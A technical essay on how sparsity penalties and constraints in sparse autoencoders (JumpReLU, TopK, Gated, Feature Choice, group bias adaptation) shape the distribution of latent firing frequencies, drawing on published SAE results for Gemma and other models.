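The feature's true frequency is 50% in every row. At a threshold of 4/3, the measured frequency would be exactly 50%, but about 9% of the firings would be false and the latent would miss about 9% of the true occurrences. The two errors cancel in the count, so a correct frequency doesn't show that the latent fires on the right tokens.

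The threshold depends on both the L0 penalty and how the rest of the SAE handles the interference. If no other latent reconstructs the interference, the latent reduces the error by reproducing its whole projection, including the interference. This is the isolated case, where $\lambda = 1$ gives a threshold of 1 and a firing frequency of 57%.

Suppose instead that other latents already reconstruct the interference perfectly. A false firing of size $\theta$ now adds $\theta^2$ to the error, while a true firing of that size still removes $\theta^2$. If $q(\theta)$ is the probability that the feature is present when the projection equals $\theta$, the expected benefit of a marginal firing is

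$$\theta^2\, q(\theta) - \theta^2\,\big(1 - q(\theta)\big) = \theta^2\,\big(2q(\theta) - 1\big).$$

Setting this equal to $\lambda = 1$ gives a threshold of about 1.43 and a frequency of about 47%. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the threshold would settle at about 1.17, because a firing below that point is more likely to be false than true. The same feature with the same penalty can therefore have a measured frequency of 57% or 47%, depending on the other latents. Separate thresholds can help because a latent that faces more interference can have a higher one.

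### The mean of the histogram and its spread

The L0 penalty charges $\lambda$ for each firing, no matter which latent fires. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this to explain why JumpReLU SAEs develop very frequent latents. Since firing frequencies sum to mean L0, the average penalty over a batch is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i = \lambda M \bar{p},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the batch and $\bar{p}$ is the mean over all $M$ latents. The penalty depends on the mean of the frequency histogram and on nothing else about its shape. If one latent goes from firing on 1% of tokens to 30%, and 29 others each drop from 2% to 1%, the penalty stays the same. As long as a very frequent latent helps the reconstruction enough, the penalty does not prevent it.

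Smith and colleagues note that a very similar argument applies to TopK, which fixes L0 directly through $k$. The argument also extends to BatchTopK, which fixes the average L0.

A dense latent still increases the sparsity penalty: one that fires on 30% of tokens adds $0.3\lambda$ to the average loss. Its threshold will rise if its marginal firings each reduce the reconstruction loss by less than $\lambda$.

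The L0 penalty is linear in each latent's firing frequency $p_i$, so it doesn't specifically suppress dense latents. This doesn't explain why JumpReLU SAEs have more dense latents than Gated SAEs, because the average L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i p_i m_i$, is also linear in each frequency. The more likely cause is $m_i$, a latent's average size when active, which Gated SAEs still penalise through their gates and the L0 penalty ignores.

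JumpReLU's training method allows different penalties because the straight-through estimator can supply gradients for other functions of the firing counts. Smith and colleagues later used this to penalise the spread of the firing-frequency histogram as well as its mean.

### Anthropic's recipe from January 2025

Anthropic kept the JumpReLU activation function in its January 2025 recipe but changed much of the training around it. For an SAE, the loss is

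$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

with $c = 4$, $\lambda_P = 0.000003$ and a suggested default of 20 for $\lambda_S$. The recipe scales the activations so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

The tanh term behaves almost exactly like an L0 penalty at these settings. A firing that contributes a vector of length 1 adds 99.9% of $\lambda_S$ to the loss, and larger firings add hardly any more. An isolated latent would minimise this loss by firing only above a strength of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, where the tanh is so flat that shrinkage is negligible. The argument about the mean and the spread therefore applies here too. The learned threshold may differ from 4.5, because the straight-through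 estimator uses the tanh's slope on either side of the jump, which gives only a rough estimate of the jump in the penalty.

Anthropic also lets the gradients from the straight-through estimator reach all parameters. In the original method, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, and only the reconstruction loss trains the encoder. With Anthropic's change, training can lower a latent's frequency by changing the direction of its encoder row to reduce the penalty, as well as by raising its threshold.

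The last term in the loss applies to latents that don't fire. For a silent latent, $f_i = 0$ and the term equals $\lambda_P \theta_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, so minimizing it lowers the threshold. Anthropic calls this term the pre-act loss, which suggests that the code uses the pre-activation in place of $f_i$. If so, the term would also raise the latent's pre-activation. Either way, the term makes the latent more likely to fire.

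The pre-act loss mostly affects latents that fire rarely. A latent that fires on one token in 2,048 is silent on the other 2,047, so even a tiny coefficient adds up, and Anthropic advises scaling it down accordingly. For a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, the loss applies on only the remaining 10%. TopK's auxiliary loss applies only after a latent has been silent for a set number of tokens, while the pre-act loss applies whenever a latent is silent. Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

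The initial encoder biases affect frequency even more directly. The recipe uses a sample of the data to set each bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the width. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input. The starting frequency is 7.6% in an SAE with 131,072 latents and 1% in an SAE with a million. Since all latents in an SAE start at the same frequency, any spread in the final histogram develops during training.

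Anthropic then increases $\lambda_S$ linearly from zero throughout training. The mean frequency has to fall by a factor of 100 for the mean L0 to end at 100, but each latent fires many times, giving it a chance to learn a useful direction, before the penalty reaches full strength. Because the penalty grows until the end, a histogram from halfway through training would probably show higher frequencies than the final one.

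Anthropic also widens the box in the straight-through estimator, setting $\varepsilon = 2$. For activations with 3,584 coordinates, as in Gemma 2 9B, this is equivalent to about 0.033 on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale, or 33 times their value. Anthropic's batches are also eight times as large, so each step would have roughly 270 times as many tokens within the box around a given threshold. The extra tokens should help most with the thresholds of rare latents, though the wider box should also make each estimate more biased.

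Anthropic thought the bias initialisation was important for avoiding dead latents, but had not extensively tested the effect of each choice. It published the recipe without frequency histograms, so it is unknown how much each part contributes to the final shape of the frequency distribution.

### An independent test on synthetic data

*Sparse but Wrong* later tested the recipe on synthetic activations with a known number of active features. It trained JumpReLU SAEs with a range of values for $\lambda_S$, and many of these values led to the correct L0. The paper attributes this result to Anthropic's training method.

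The mean firing frequency was therefore correct too, although individual latents could still have the wrong frequency.

This stability probably comes from a gap between the pre-activations that interference produces and those that real features produce. If interference stays below 0.5 and features always exceed 1, every threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives the same firings. The example with two normal distributions has no such gap, so its measured frequency falls from 75% to 45% as the threshold rises.

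It is less clear whether language models' activations have such gaps. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues guess that most features are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, but that the model represents its confidence in them as a continuous strength. Intermediate levels of confidence would then fill the gap, so the firing frequency would again depend on the threshold.

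*Sparse but Wrong* offers some indirect evidence from language models. It treats high similarity between decoder columns as a sign that L0 is wrong, because latents that mix several features tend to point in more similar directions. In BatchTopK SAEs on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, this similarity rose sharply at low L0 but changed little over a wide range of higher values. The measure can therefore rule out an L0 that is much too low, but it doesn't identify one correct value as clearly as the synthetic data does.

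The original method can also work on synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* kept it but set both the initial threshold and $\varepsilon$ to 1, and adjusted the penalty automatically to reach a target L0. Its JumpReLU SAEs performed well and had few dead latents. The straight-through estimator's settings may therefore explain part of the success of Anthropic's recipe, separately from the tanh penalty and the pre-act loss.

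### Penalties in released JumpReLU SAEs

The best-known public JumpReLU SAEs are in Gemma Scope, Google's 2024 collection for the Gemma 2 models, which uses the plain L0 penalty. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the learned thresholds for Gemma 2 2B and observes that they seem to increase from layer to layer. Latents in later layers could still fire as often as those in earlier layers if activations also grow with depth.

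The plain L0 penalty remains in use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses it to train domain-specific JumpReLU SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, and promise to release the weights within months. Their loss equation contains the plain L0 penalty, but their list of settings gives $\lambda = 1$ "with a target $L_0$". The target was 80 or 160 in their tests on the smallest model.

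These settings match a variant that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had proposed, also with $\lambda = 1$:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2.$$

If He and colleagues used this form, a firing no longer adds a fixed amount to the loss. With a target of 80, one more firing on a token that has 100 active latents adds about 0.0064. On a token with 60 active latents, it lowers the penalty by about 0.0061, so it can lower the total loss even if it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

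A latent's threshold is the same on every token, so it can only respond to the average cost of its marginal firings. Latents that tend to fire on tokens with many other active latents should end up with higher thresholds, and latents that fire on tokens with few should end up with lower ones. Averaged over tokens, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left[ \left( \frac{\text{mean } L0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L0)}{(L_0^{\text{target}})^2} \right],$$

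so it also discourages variation in L0 between tokens, much as TopK forbids it. An implementation that compared the target with the average L0 of a batch would lack the second term. Neither version penalises the spread of frequencies between latents directly.

The L0 target also controls sparsity less strictly than TopK's $k$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues came close to their targets on Gemma 2 9B, but *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* reports large deviations after adding random noise to the pre-activations. With a target of 256, mean L0 fell to 203 and 122 at the two highest noise levels, but was 30% above the target at a lower level. At an L0 of 122, the mean firing frequency is less than half that of a TopK SAE with $k = 256$ and the same width.

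## Penalties and constraints that target firing frequency

An L0 penalty does not depend on how much firing frequencies vary across latents, so some researchers have added a loss term that penalizes each firing more heavily when the latent fires often. Others set in advance how often each latent may fire.

### The quadratic-frequency penalty

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues kept the JumpReLU architecture and changed only its penalty. They added a term proportional to the mean squared firing frequency, with a new setting $p_0$ for the frequency around which that term starts to dominate. A penalty that fits their description is

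$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i \left( 1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0} \right),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the training batch. For a latent far below $p_0$, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty is almost the same as under L0. Far above $p_0$, the penalty grows with the square of the frequency.

With $p_0 = 0.1$, one latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds $0.3 \times (1 + 3) = 1.2$ to the new penalty, in units of $\lambda$. Three latents that each fire on a different third of those tokens add $3 \times 0.1 \times (1 + 1) = 0.6$. The L0 penalty is 0.3 in both cases. Replacing the dense latent with three rarer ones therefore halves the new penalty, even if the reconstruction doesn't improve. Further splitting saves less. Ten latents that each fire on 3% of all tokens add 0.39, and no number of latents can bring the total below 0.3.

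The saving depends on the new latents firing on different tokens. Two latents that both fired on the whole 30% would add 2.4, twice as much as one. The encoder also has to distinguish the tokens. Latents that share an encoder direction and differ only in their thresholds can't fire on separate sets of tokens, because a token that passes the highest threshold also passes the lower ones. Splitting the tokens requires a second direction in the activations, such as one that separates code from prose.

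One more firing raises the penalty by its slope, $\lambda(1 + 2p/p_0)$, so the increase now depends on how often the latent fires. For an isolated latent with a unit decoder column, the best threshold rises from $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to $\sqrt{\lambda(1 + 2p/p_0)}$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.53 for a latent that ends up firing on 30% of tokens, but stays at about 0.2 for one that fires on 0.05% of tokens.

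Higher thresholds may not be enough to remove a dense latent. Suppose a feature is present on half of all tokens and its strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. With $\lambda = 0.04$, an isolated latent for this feature fires on 41% of tokens under L0 and on 30% under the quadratic-frequency penalty. Lowering the rate to 10% under the quadratic penalty would require $\lambda$ to be about 22 times as large, or other latents to represent part of the feature.

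Smith and colleagues let the penalty's gradient reach only the thresholds, as in the original JumpReLU method, so the penalty can't directly train other latents to take over from a dense one. When a dense latent's threshold rises, it stops firing on some tokens. The reconstruction error on those tokens grows, and that error trains the latents still active there. Any splitting of the dense latent presumably happens indirectly, through this error.

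### Squaring the frequency alone

A simpler penalty would drop the L0 term and charge for squared frequency only, which would also remove the need to choose $p_0$. Smith and colleagues mention this option and explain why they prefer not to use it. The mean squared frequency has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2 = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

When the mean $\bar{p}$ is fixed, minimising the left side minimises the variance. The penalty therefore pulls every latent towards the same frequency, removing rare latents as well as dense ones from the histogram.

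The cost of one more firing shows why the rare end suffers. In units of $\lambda$ and with $p_0 = 0.1$, the costs under the three penalties are:

| Latent's firing frequency | L0 | Quadratic-frequency | Squared only ($\sum_i p_i^2/p_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.002 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The purely squared penalty adds almost nothing to the loss when a latent with a firing frequency of 0.01% fires. The latent's threshold therefore falls, and it starts to fire on faint traces of its feature and on interference from other features. Its frequency rises until further firings add about as much penalty as they remove in reconstruction error. The L0 term in the quadratic-frequency penalty prevents this by making the penalty at least $\lambda$ per firing for every latent.

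### The test on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT, using instruction-tuning data. They tested the new penalty at two values of $p_0$ meant to suppress latents with firing frequencies above about 10%, and compared the resulting SAEs with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

At the same L0, the new penalty gave slightly worse reconstructions than standard JumpReLU. Some loss was to be expected, because training no longer optimised only the trade-off between reconstruction and L0. The results still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

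The penalty suppressed the high-frequency latents, and the rest of the histogram kept its shape, especially at one of the two values of $p_0$. This agrees with the slopes in the table, which hardly differ from L0's below 1%. The histogram doesn't show where the dense latents' firings went. In the earlier example, an SAE of this width had 78 dense latents firing at 30%. If each split into 30 latents firing at 1%, the 2,340 new latents would make up 1.8% of the width, which would be easy to miss in a histogram of raw counts.

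### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by showing a language model text on which a latent fired at various strengths, and some on which it didn't fire, and asking it to explain the latent. The model then used its explanation to estimate the latent's highest activation in new passages. The latent's score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

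The usual way to score a whole SAE is to average over its latents. Smith and colleagues argue that this gives dense latents too little weight, and recommend reporting a second average in which each latent counts in proportion to its frequency:

$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i, \qquad \text{frequency-weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$, and the denominator of the weighted average is the mean L0. The uniform average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the SAE, while the weighted average is the expected score of a firing picked at random from the text. The weighted average is closer to what someone sees when they look up which latents are active on a sentence.

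The uniform and firing-weighted averages can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Suppose one SAE has 131,072 latents and a mean L0 of 64, and 78 of its latents are dense, each firing on 30% of tokens. The dense latents score 0.1 and all the others score 0.7. A second SAE of the same size has no dense latents, and every latent scores 0.65. The first SAE has the higher uniform average, 0.70 to 0.65, because the 78 dense latents are a negligible share of its width. But its weighted average is lower, 0.48 to 0.65, because those latents produce 37% of its firings.

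Smith and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an SAE could use $n$ latents to copy the $n$ coordinates of the activation and use the rest for bigrams (specific pairs of adjacent tokens). For Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 coordinates, the copying latents would be 2.7% of the latents in an SAE of width 131,072. The uniform score would be excellent, even though nearly every firing would come from the copying latents, which explain nothing.

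In the Gemma test, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better than the JumpReLU variants. The weighted averages separated the methods more clearly. The new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU, while Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0.

For most of the SAEs, the weighted average interpretability also fell as L0 increased. For SAEs with the new penalty, it rose beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues say they have no good explanation. The weighting may account for part of the difference. In an ordinary SAE, the extra firings at high L0 may go mostly to dense latents, which would give the least interpretable latents more and more weight. A frequency penalty would prevent that. This would explain why the score doesn't fall, but not why it rises.

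Frequency weighting also has limits. Its weights depend on the text, so the same SAE can score differently on chat data and web pages. And it counts every firing equally, however weak.

### Whether splitting hides the problem

Smith and colleagues worry that their penalty may split uninterpretable dense latents into several that fire less often but are no easier to interpret. They note the same could be happening in Gated SAEs.

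The average score, weighted by firing frequency, gives some evidence on this. If a latent that fires 30% of the time and scores 0.1 splits into three latents that each fire 10% of the time and also score 0.1, the weighted average stays the same. A higher average therefore means firings have moved to latents with better scores. But one of the new latents can be easier to describe than the original without being closer to anything the language model represents.

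Suppose a model stores a cyclical quantity as a point on a circle, and every token has a value on it. An SAE can represent the circle with four latents that point in both directions along two axes. Each fires on half of all tokens, and none has an obvious meaning alone. The SAE could instead use twenty latents that each cover an 18-degree arc and fire on 5% of tokens, with an error of at most 2.4% of the squared length. Each of these would have a simple description, such as a narrow range of values, so they would score well on interpretability. But someone who studied them one at a time would have more trouble noticing that they belong to a single circle.

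In this example, L0 already favours the twenty latents if the SAE has spare width, because the number active on each token drops from two to one, which lowers the penalty by $1\lambda$. The quadratic-frequency penalty with $p_0 = 0.1$ falls from $12\lambda$ to $1.5\lambda$, a drop of $10.5\lambda$. The incentive to split a dense subspace is thus about ten times as strong, so splitting would lower the total loss even with a much larger increase in reconstruction error.

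Dense subspaces like this may exist in real models. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace spanned by very frequent latents recurs across random seeds, although the individual latents do not. Smith and colleagues accept that dense latents may represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet. Some dense latents could be legitimate and others pathological, in which case a penalty on frequency can't remove only the pathological ones.

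The spread of firing frequencies may matter because one justification for sparsity is that it gives a short description of the activation. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the length of such a description depends on the pattern of firings as well as on L0. By that standard, splitting a latent lengthens the description. Recording whether one latent at 30% fires takes at least 0.88 bits per token on average, while recording which of three mutually exclusive latents at 10% fires, if any, takes 1.36 bits. The extra half bit is worthwhile only if distinguishing the three latents helps with something else.

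Smith and colleagues didn't test their SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, and they are unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. I think the test shows that a frequency penalty can remove the latents that fire most often without giving up much else. It gives much weaker evidence that the resulting latents are better.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind nevertheless trained all the models in its next public release, Gemma Scope 2, with a frequency penalty, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

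The main sparsity penalty in Gemma Scope 2 has a confusingly similar name, the "quadratic L0 penalty". It is a rescaled form of the target-based penalty from the JumpReLU section, and it squares the gap between L0 and a target, not the frequency of each latent. The frequency penalty is a secondary term that specifically targets high-frequency latents. McDougall and colleagues describe this term in words but don't give its formula.

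The main penalty keeps the total number of firings near the target, and the secondary penalty raises the loss when the same latents repeatedly account for those firings.

With an aggressive version of the secondary penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They measured firing frequencies on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens, excluding special tokens. This result is stronger than the sharp reduction in the earlier test, and it covers several model sizes and depths. But the penalty itself removed these latents, so we can't infer from their absence how many frequent signals Gemma 3's activations contain. The first Gemma Scope, on which Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, is more informative about this because its plain L0 penalty doesn't specifically target dense latents.

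Even among latents in Gemma 3 1B with firing frequencies below 10%, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable than the rare ones. This time the scoring model only had to predict whether a latent fired on a passage, not how strongly, so the trend appears under two different scoring methods.

Gemma Scope 2 also uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, which requires the first latents in an SAE to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Smith and colleagues had listed combining this loss with the frequency penalty as untested. The two may conflict. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post announcing another set of SAEs, recommends Matryoshka training for finding general, high-frequency concepts such as parts of speech. A latent that fired on every noun would probably fire on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary English, and the frequency penalty would then discourage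 it.

### Feature Choice: a fixed number of firings per latent

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE fixes each latent's firing frequency instead of letting training determine it. It keeps the $m_i$ largest pre-activations of latent $i$ across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the latent fires on a fraction $m_i/B$ of the tokens in every batch, provided that at least $m_i$ of its pre-activations are positive. This fixes the column totals in the table of firings from the first section, whereas TopK fixes the row totals. Ayonrinde likens the rule to Expert Choice routing in mixture-of-experts models, where each specialised subnetwork processes a fixed number of tokens.

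Each latent's threshold is its own $m_i$-th largest pre-activation in the batch, so it no longer competes with other latents for a place. Its firings on different tokens trade off against each other instead, and the number of latents active on a token can vary freely.

The rule works well only if each latent gets a suitable allotment. The four-token example from the BatchTopK section had eight firings and five latents. Latent b had the values 7 and 1, and latent c had 6, 5 and 0.5. With allotments of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 for latents a to e, Feature Choice gives the same firings and squared error (6.25) as BatchTopK. If the allotments of b and c are swapped, b also fires at 1 and c no longer fires at 5, which raises the error to 30.25.

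Ayonrinde considered two ways to set the allotments. The uniform version gives every latent the same number of tokens, on the argument that equally frequent latents convey the most information about a token, assuming that all features are about equally informative. The second version follows a Zipf distribution that Ayonrinde had fitted to existing TopK SAEs, in which $m_i$ is proportional to $1/(i + 6.8)$ for the latent at rank $i$.

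This curve requires many dense latents. Ayonrinde trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 small with batches of 1,536 tokens and a sparsity of 0.8%. If that is the mean frequency, a latent gets 12.3 tokens per batch on average. At a width of 6,144, the formula assigns the first latent 94% of the batch, the hundredth about 7% and the last about 0.12%, which is fewer than two tokens. The top 66 latents would each fire on more than 10% of tokens and together supply about a third of all firings. The quadratic-frequency penalty would lower the frequencies of these same latents.

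Training has two phases. The first uses Mutual Choice, Ayonrinde's name for the BatchTopK rule, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents and a second one for "dying" latents. A latent counts as dying if it is in the least frequent quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank. The second loss trains these latents to reconstruct the remaining error, so it helps them before they are dead. In the optional second phase, Feature Choice replaces Mutual Choice and training needs no auxiliary losses.

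SAEs from both phases preserved more of GPT-2's performance than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The Zipf version of Feature Choice beat the uniform one by more than 10% in performance recovered, which Ayonrinde takes as further evidence that natural features differ in frequency. I find this plausible, but the comparison may favour the Zipf version. If both versions started from SAEs trained with Mutual Choice, their latents already had very unequal frequencies, and the uniform rule undid more of what the SAEs had learned in the first phase.

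Feature Choice SAEs had no dead latents. This follows almost directly from the rule, because a latent with a positive allotment has to fire somewhere, so it doesn't show that every latent learned a feature. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100,000. If its latent has to fire at least once in every 1,536 tokens, it will fire about 65 times for each real occurrence. The smallest allotment then determines the lowest frequencies in the histogram, however rare the concepts are.

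Large batches reduce this problem, and Ayonrinde stresses that they should be large enough for each latent to fire every few batches. Very wide SAEs therefore need very large batches. With a mean L0 of 300, a batch would need about 113,000 tokens for each of 34 million latents to fire once. The paper reports no dead latents in an SAE of that width, although the widest SAEs in its stated setup have only 24,576 latents.

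### Group bias adaptation

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) sets frequency targets for groups of latents instead of individual ones. Its method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into $K$ equally sized groups and gives each group half the target frequency of the one before, starting at a value such as 10%. A single target for all latents would be too low for a common feature such as "cat" or too high for a rare one such as "marmoset".

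Ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error trains everything except the encoder biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases using each latent's recent frequency $\hat{p}_i$ and its largest recent pre-activation $r_i$, set to zero if negative. For a latent in a group with target $p_k$, the rule is

$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_- r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i > p_k, \\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+ \bar{r}_k,\; 0) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i < 10^{-6}, \end{cases}$$

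where $\bar{r}_k$ is the average of $r_i$ over the live latents in the group, and $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ are small step sizes. A latent that fires too often gets a lower bias. One that has practically stopped firing gets a higher bias, scaled to the activations of its group because it has none of its own to go by.

The bias doesn't change while a latent's firing frequency is between one in a million and its target. The targets are therefore upper limits, and a latent in the 10% group can settle at 0.01%. They also allow a high L0. With ten groups, 65,536 latents and a first target of 10%, the limits sum to about 1,300 active latents per token, so the actual L0 depends on how far below their limits the latents settle.

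Chen and colleagues use a statistical model in which each activation is a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative weights. There can be more feature directions than coordinates. Under this model and some further conditions, they prove that bias adaptation recovers every feature. The grouped version is a practical variant for language models, whose activations may not satisfy those conditions.

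In controlled experiments, the version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* published at the ICLR conference in 2026 finds that a latent reliably learns a single feature when its firing frequency matches the feature's frequency in the data, an effect the paper calls neuron resonance. When the true frequencies are unknown, using a range of target frequencies makes a match more likely. If resonance also holds in language models, forcing the latent for a very common feature to fire less than 10% of the time could damage that latent, which is another reason for caution about the penalties in Gemma Scope 2.

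Chen and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, group bias adaptation traded off sparsity and reconstruction about as well as TopK and learned latents that were more consistent across random seeds. L1 SAEs were also consistent but had a worse trade-off. Chen and colleagues later extended the tests to models with up to two billion parameters. They describe the method as needing no tuning, but the first target frequency and the number of groups still directly shape the histogram of firing frequencies.

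If a feature is more common than the highest target and has nearly the same strength wherever it occurs, its latent fires on all the occurrences or on none, whatever the bias. The rule would therefore keep lowering the bias until the latent stopped firing. The lower limit of −1 on the bias is meant to prevent this by letting the latent exceed its target. Since each input has length one, the limit can help only if the latent's weights are large enough, or the inputs far enough from the bias subtracted before encoding, for the dot product to exceed 1.

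The outcome is different for a feature whose strength varies widely. If the feature is present on 40% of tokens and its latent belongs to the 10% group, the bias can fall until the latent fires only on the strongest quarter of the feature's occurrences. The histogram then shows a frequency of 10% instead of 40%.

If most latents ended up near their limits, the histogram would have the same number of latents at each halving of frequency, and the most frequent group would supply about half of all firings. Under the Zipf curve in Feature Choice, the number of latents instead roughly doubles at each halving over most of the range. The designer's choice of targets could therefore determine whether an SAE trained on the same activations has a nearly flat histogram or one that rises steeply towards rare latents.

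## Side-by-side measurements of the histograms

How a method penalizes each firing suggests what its histogram should look like. The table below lists the penalties and expected histograms for SAEs of the same width and mean L0. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty, $\theta$ is a threshold, $p$ is a latent's firing frequency, and $p_0$ is the frequency around which the quadratic term starts to dominate.

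| Mechanism | A latent fires when | Cost of one more firing | Expected effect on the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | its pre-activation is above zero | $\lambda$ times the size of the firing | few dense latents; weak features fire less often than they occur |
| Gated SAE | its gate pre-activation is above zero | $\lambda$ times the gate value | few dense latents, as under L1 |
| TopK | it is among the $k$ largest on the token | squared strength of the best latent left out on that token | room for dense latents; extra firings on simple tokens |
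| BatchTopK | it is among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ tokens | about $\theta^2$ on every token | room for dense latents; fewer firings on simple tokens |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | its pre-activation is above its own threshold | $\lambda$ | room for dense latents |
| JumpReLU with the quadratic-frequency penalty | its pre-activation is above its own threshold | $\lambda(1 + 2p/p_0)$ | few latents far above $p_0$, little change elsewhere |

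The last column comes mostly from calculations about single latents. If these hold for trained SAEs, L1 and Gated SAEs should have fewer dense latents than TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, because L1 and Gated SAEs penalize strong firings more than weak ones. Two teams published counts in mid-2024 that test parts of this prediction.

### Anthropic's counts from June 2024

In its June 2024 update, Anthropic counted the latents above two cut-offs in four SAEs:

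| SAE | Mean L0 | Latents above 1% of tokens | Latents above 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The update's text concludes that TopK and Gated SAEs have more dense latents than the standard SAE. This holds for TopK at both cut-offs, even at $k = 20$, where the TopK SAE has only about half as many firings to distribute. It holds for the Gated SAE only at 0.1%. The update gives no counts at 10%.

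The Gated SAE's histogram has an unusually sharp upper edge, with thousands of latents at firing frequencies between 0.1% and 1% and almost none above 1%. Raising the cut-off from 0.1% to 1% reduces the number of latents above it by a factor of 625, compared with 28 in the L1 SAE and 31 and 53 in the TopK SAEs.

The L1 SAE has a very different distribution. By the earlier calculation, at least 21.5 of its 38 firings per token must come from latents that fire on at most 0.1% of tokens. Each of those adds at most 0.001 firings per token, so there must be more than 21,000 of them. If their average frequency were 0.05%, there would have to be 43,000. These can't be the nearly dead latents, because those add almost nothing to L0.

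No TopK row has the same L0 as the Gated SAE, but interpolating between the two TopK rows on logarithmic scales gives rough estimates of 155 latents with firing frequencies above 1% and 5,700 above 0.1% at $k = 37$. The Gated SAE has nearly as many above 0.1%, but TopK would have about 19 times as many above 1%. By this estimate, the two methods differ mainly in their few hundred most frequently firing latents.

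The TopK rows also show how strongly L0 affects such counts. Raising $k$ from 20 to 50 multiplied the total number of firings by 2.5 and the number of latents above 1% by 4.8. A uniform shift of the histogram would have about the same effect. If every frequency rose by a factor of 2.5, the latents above 1% at $k = 50$ would be those above 0.4% at $k = 20$. A straight line through the two counts for $k = 20$, again on logarithmic scales, gives an estimate of 262 such latents, and the actual count at $k = 50$ was 261. Such close agreement is partly luck, but the increase in firings alone seems enough to explain the larger number of frequent latents at $k = 50$.

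Several other differences between the runs could affect the counts. Anthropic put more effort into tuning its standard SAE than into tuning the other two kinds. It constrained the lengths of the decoder columns in the TopK SAEs but not in the Gated SAE. It also trained the TopK SAEs without an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Dead latents leave more firings for the rest, which could have inflated the TopK counts. The update doesn't list the widths of the four SAEs, and each row is a single run.

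### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed several of these differences when they compared TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs a month later. All their SAEs had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens with the same learning rate and batch size. The TopK SAEs used the AuxK loss. For each method, they trained SAEs at several sparsity levels on layers 9, 20 and 31.

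In a plot of the share of frequent latents against fidelity, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents with firing frequencies above 10% than Gated SAEs. Fidelity was measured by the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations. The share of frequent latents was close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, which were also the least faithful, and stayed below 0.06% even at the highest L0.

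Gated SAEs had about as many latents above the 1% cut-off as JumpReLU SAEs, except among the most faithful SAEs, where Gated SAEs had considerably more. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many latents above the cut-off as TopK SAEs, or fewer, at both cut-offs and in all three layers.

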